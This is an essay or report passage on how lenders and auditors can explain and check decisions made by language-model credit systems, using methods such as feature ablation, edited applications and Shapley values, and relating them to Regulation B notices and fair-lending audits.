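Lenders' current methods need a list of factors, which a credit model has because someone chose its inputs. A language model can take a whole letter as input, and nobody has decided in advance which parts of it are factors. Suppose an applicant writes that they have moved between seasonal jobs since the local factory closed. The model might respond to the irregular income, the short time in each job, the area, or the style of the writing. Deleting the sentence would show whether the margin changes, but not which of these mattered.

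Internal features can suggest where to look for the cause of an error. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine-learning practitioners investigated errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The software first ranked SAE features by multiplying each feature's activity by the output's sensitivity to it, a quick estimate of the effect of switching the feature off. The practitioners then suppressed the features they suspected and watched how the prediction changed. In one task, the model was less likely to assign a high-status job to a woman than to a man, and a feature labelled "woman" ranked near the top.

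All eight participants recognised the gender bias, and seven recognised the error in the other task, where text written on a picture misled the model. Encouragingly, six said they now based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not on how plausible the explanation sounded. But all eight corrected both errors, including people who had not worked out what was wrong or which feature was responsible, so a correction did not prove that they understood the cause. Labarta and colleagues introduced suppression only after participants had studied the rankings, so practice may explain part of the improvement in their reasoning.

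For a lending model, the safest use of such a ranking is to suggest hypotheses that someone then tests by editing the application's text. If a feature for irregular income is active on the applicant's sentence and suppressing it raises the margin, the lender can rewrite the sentence to describe steady work in the same area and run the application again. If the margin rises by about as much, the two results support each other. Otherwise, the feature probably represents something else, or suppressing it had side effects.

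Internal tests may also reveal a proxy that nobody thought to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that methods based on human-defined concepts can detect a stand-in for caste without a caste label. A researcher can learn the concept from separate examples and then measure how sensitive the model is to it. Karvonen and Marks did something similar with race. They learned directions from one set of prompts and used them to edit the model, which closed a gap caused by college affiliations in another set. An auditor could apply such an edit to a lender's files, find the applications whose margins changed most, and read them to see what they have in common.

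The third possible benefit is showing that a stated reason played no part in a decision. If a model writes that it rejected someone because of unstable employment, a lender might ablate the matching feature and find that the decision doesn't change. I think this is the weakest of the three arguments, because a backup elsewhere in the network can produce the same null result even when the reason is genuine. Removing the employment details from the application removes every internal copy, as long as nothing else in the file implies them. If the decision still doesn't change, the test isn't conclusive, because another problem may be enough for denial, but the result has fewer possible explanations.

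### Why editing the application is usually better

American law requires lenders to disclose the factors they considered or scored, but not to describe the mechanism. An internal feature may not correspond to a factor. Near the end of the network, the feature with the largest effect could well be a summary such as "too risky". Ablating it would reverse many denials, but a lender that gave it as the reason would be telling applicants little more than that they had failed to reach a qualifying score, an explanation that is insufficient under Regulation B.

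Edited applications also stay closer to the model's usual input. Changing a debt figure from $40,000 to $10,000 gives the model ordinary text, whereas an edit to its activations can create a state that no text produces. This advantage is only partial, because Shapley values mix entries from two people's applications and can combine a very large loan with a very low income. Sudjianto and Burakov kept related entries together but did not check whether the resulting combinations were plausible.

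Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for a short form. The mortgage form has five factors if we treat the loan amount and the loan-to-value ratio as one, so each reference applicant requires 32 runs. With 50 references, as in the simulation, one denial requires at most 1,600 runs. A lender could instead change one factor at a time to a fixed reference value and report the margins, which takes five runs plus the original. This would miss some interactions, but every result would correspond to an application that someone can read.

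A lender that rents a model often can't edit its activations, which may rule out internal interventions however accurate they are. *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023) advised lenders to seek contracts that let them examine an outside company's model before committing to it. Editing applications requires much less cooperation from that company. But if the model returns only an A or a B, the lender can see whether an edit reverses the decision but not how far it moves the applicant toward the threshold. The lender therefore can't rank factors for an applicant who is far from the threshold.

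### Different evidence for notices and audits

A notice concerns one applicant, has to go out within weeks, and should name a few factors the person can recognise, so I would choose edits to the application, with a reference fixed in advance and close to the approval threshold. The lender should run each edit on the model that made the decision, not on a simpler imitation of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classes mechanistic interpretability as immature and not yet a compliance tool. That seems right for individual notices, because an error in the label of one feature could put the same false reason in thousands of letters.

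An audit can tolerate more uncertainty, because a suspicious result leads to another test rather than a letter to the applicant. Auditors can also choose their cases, spend weeks on them, and repeat an ablation with several reference values. Often they mainly want to know whether the lender's list of factors is complete. To start checking, they can take a rejected application, replace every listed factor with the values of an approved applicant, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the model still denies the loan, something outside the list is enough for a denial. Even if the decision changes, the margin may reveal a smaller influence from outside the list.

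Internal methods become useful at that point. The auditors could search for features that are active on the remaining text, suppress them together, and compare the effect with that of suppressing equally strong random features. In a fair-lending audit, they would first compare approval rates and change names in matched applications, then repeat these steps for features or directions linked to race or sex. Failing to find any would not rule out discrimination, as Tripathy and Buckmann's unsuccessful search for race features showed.

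As a final test, the lender should change any suspected factor in the application itself. If rewriting the letter confirms that the model penalised seasonal work, the lender has found a factor that it could not have given in its notices. It must then either stop the model from using that factor or add it to the reasons it can give.
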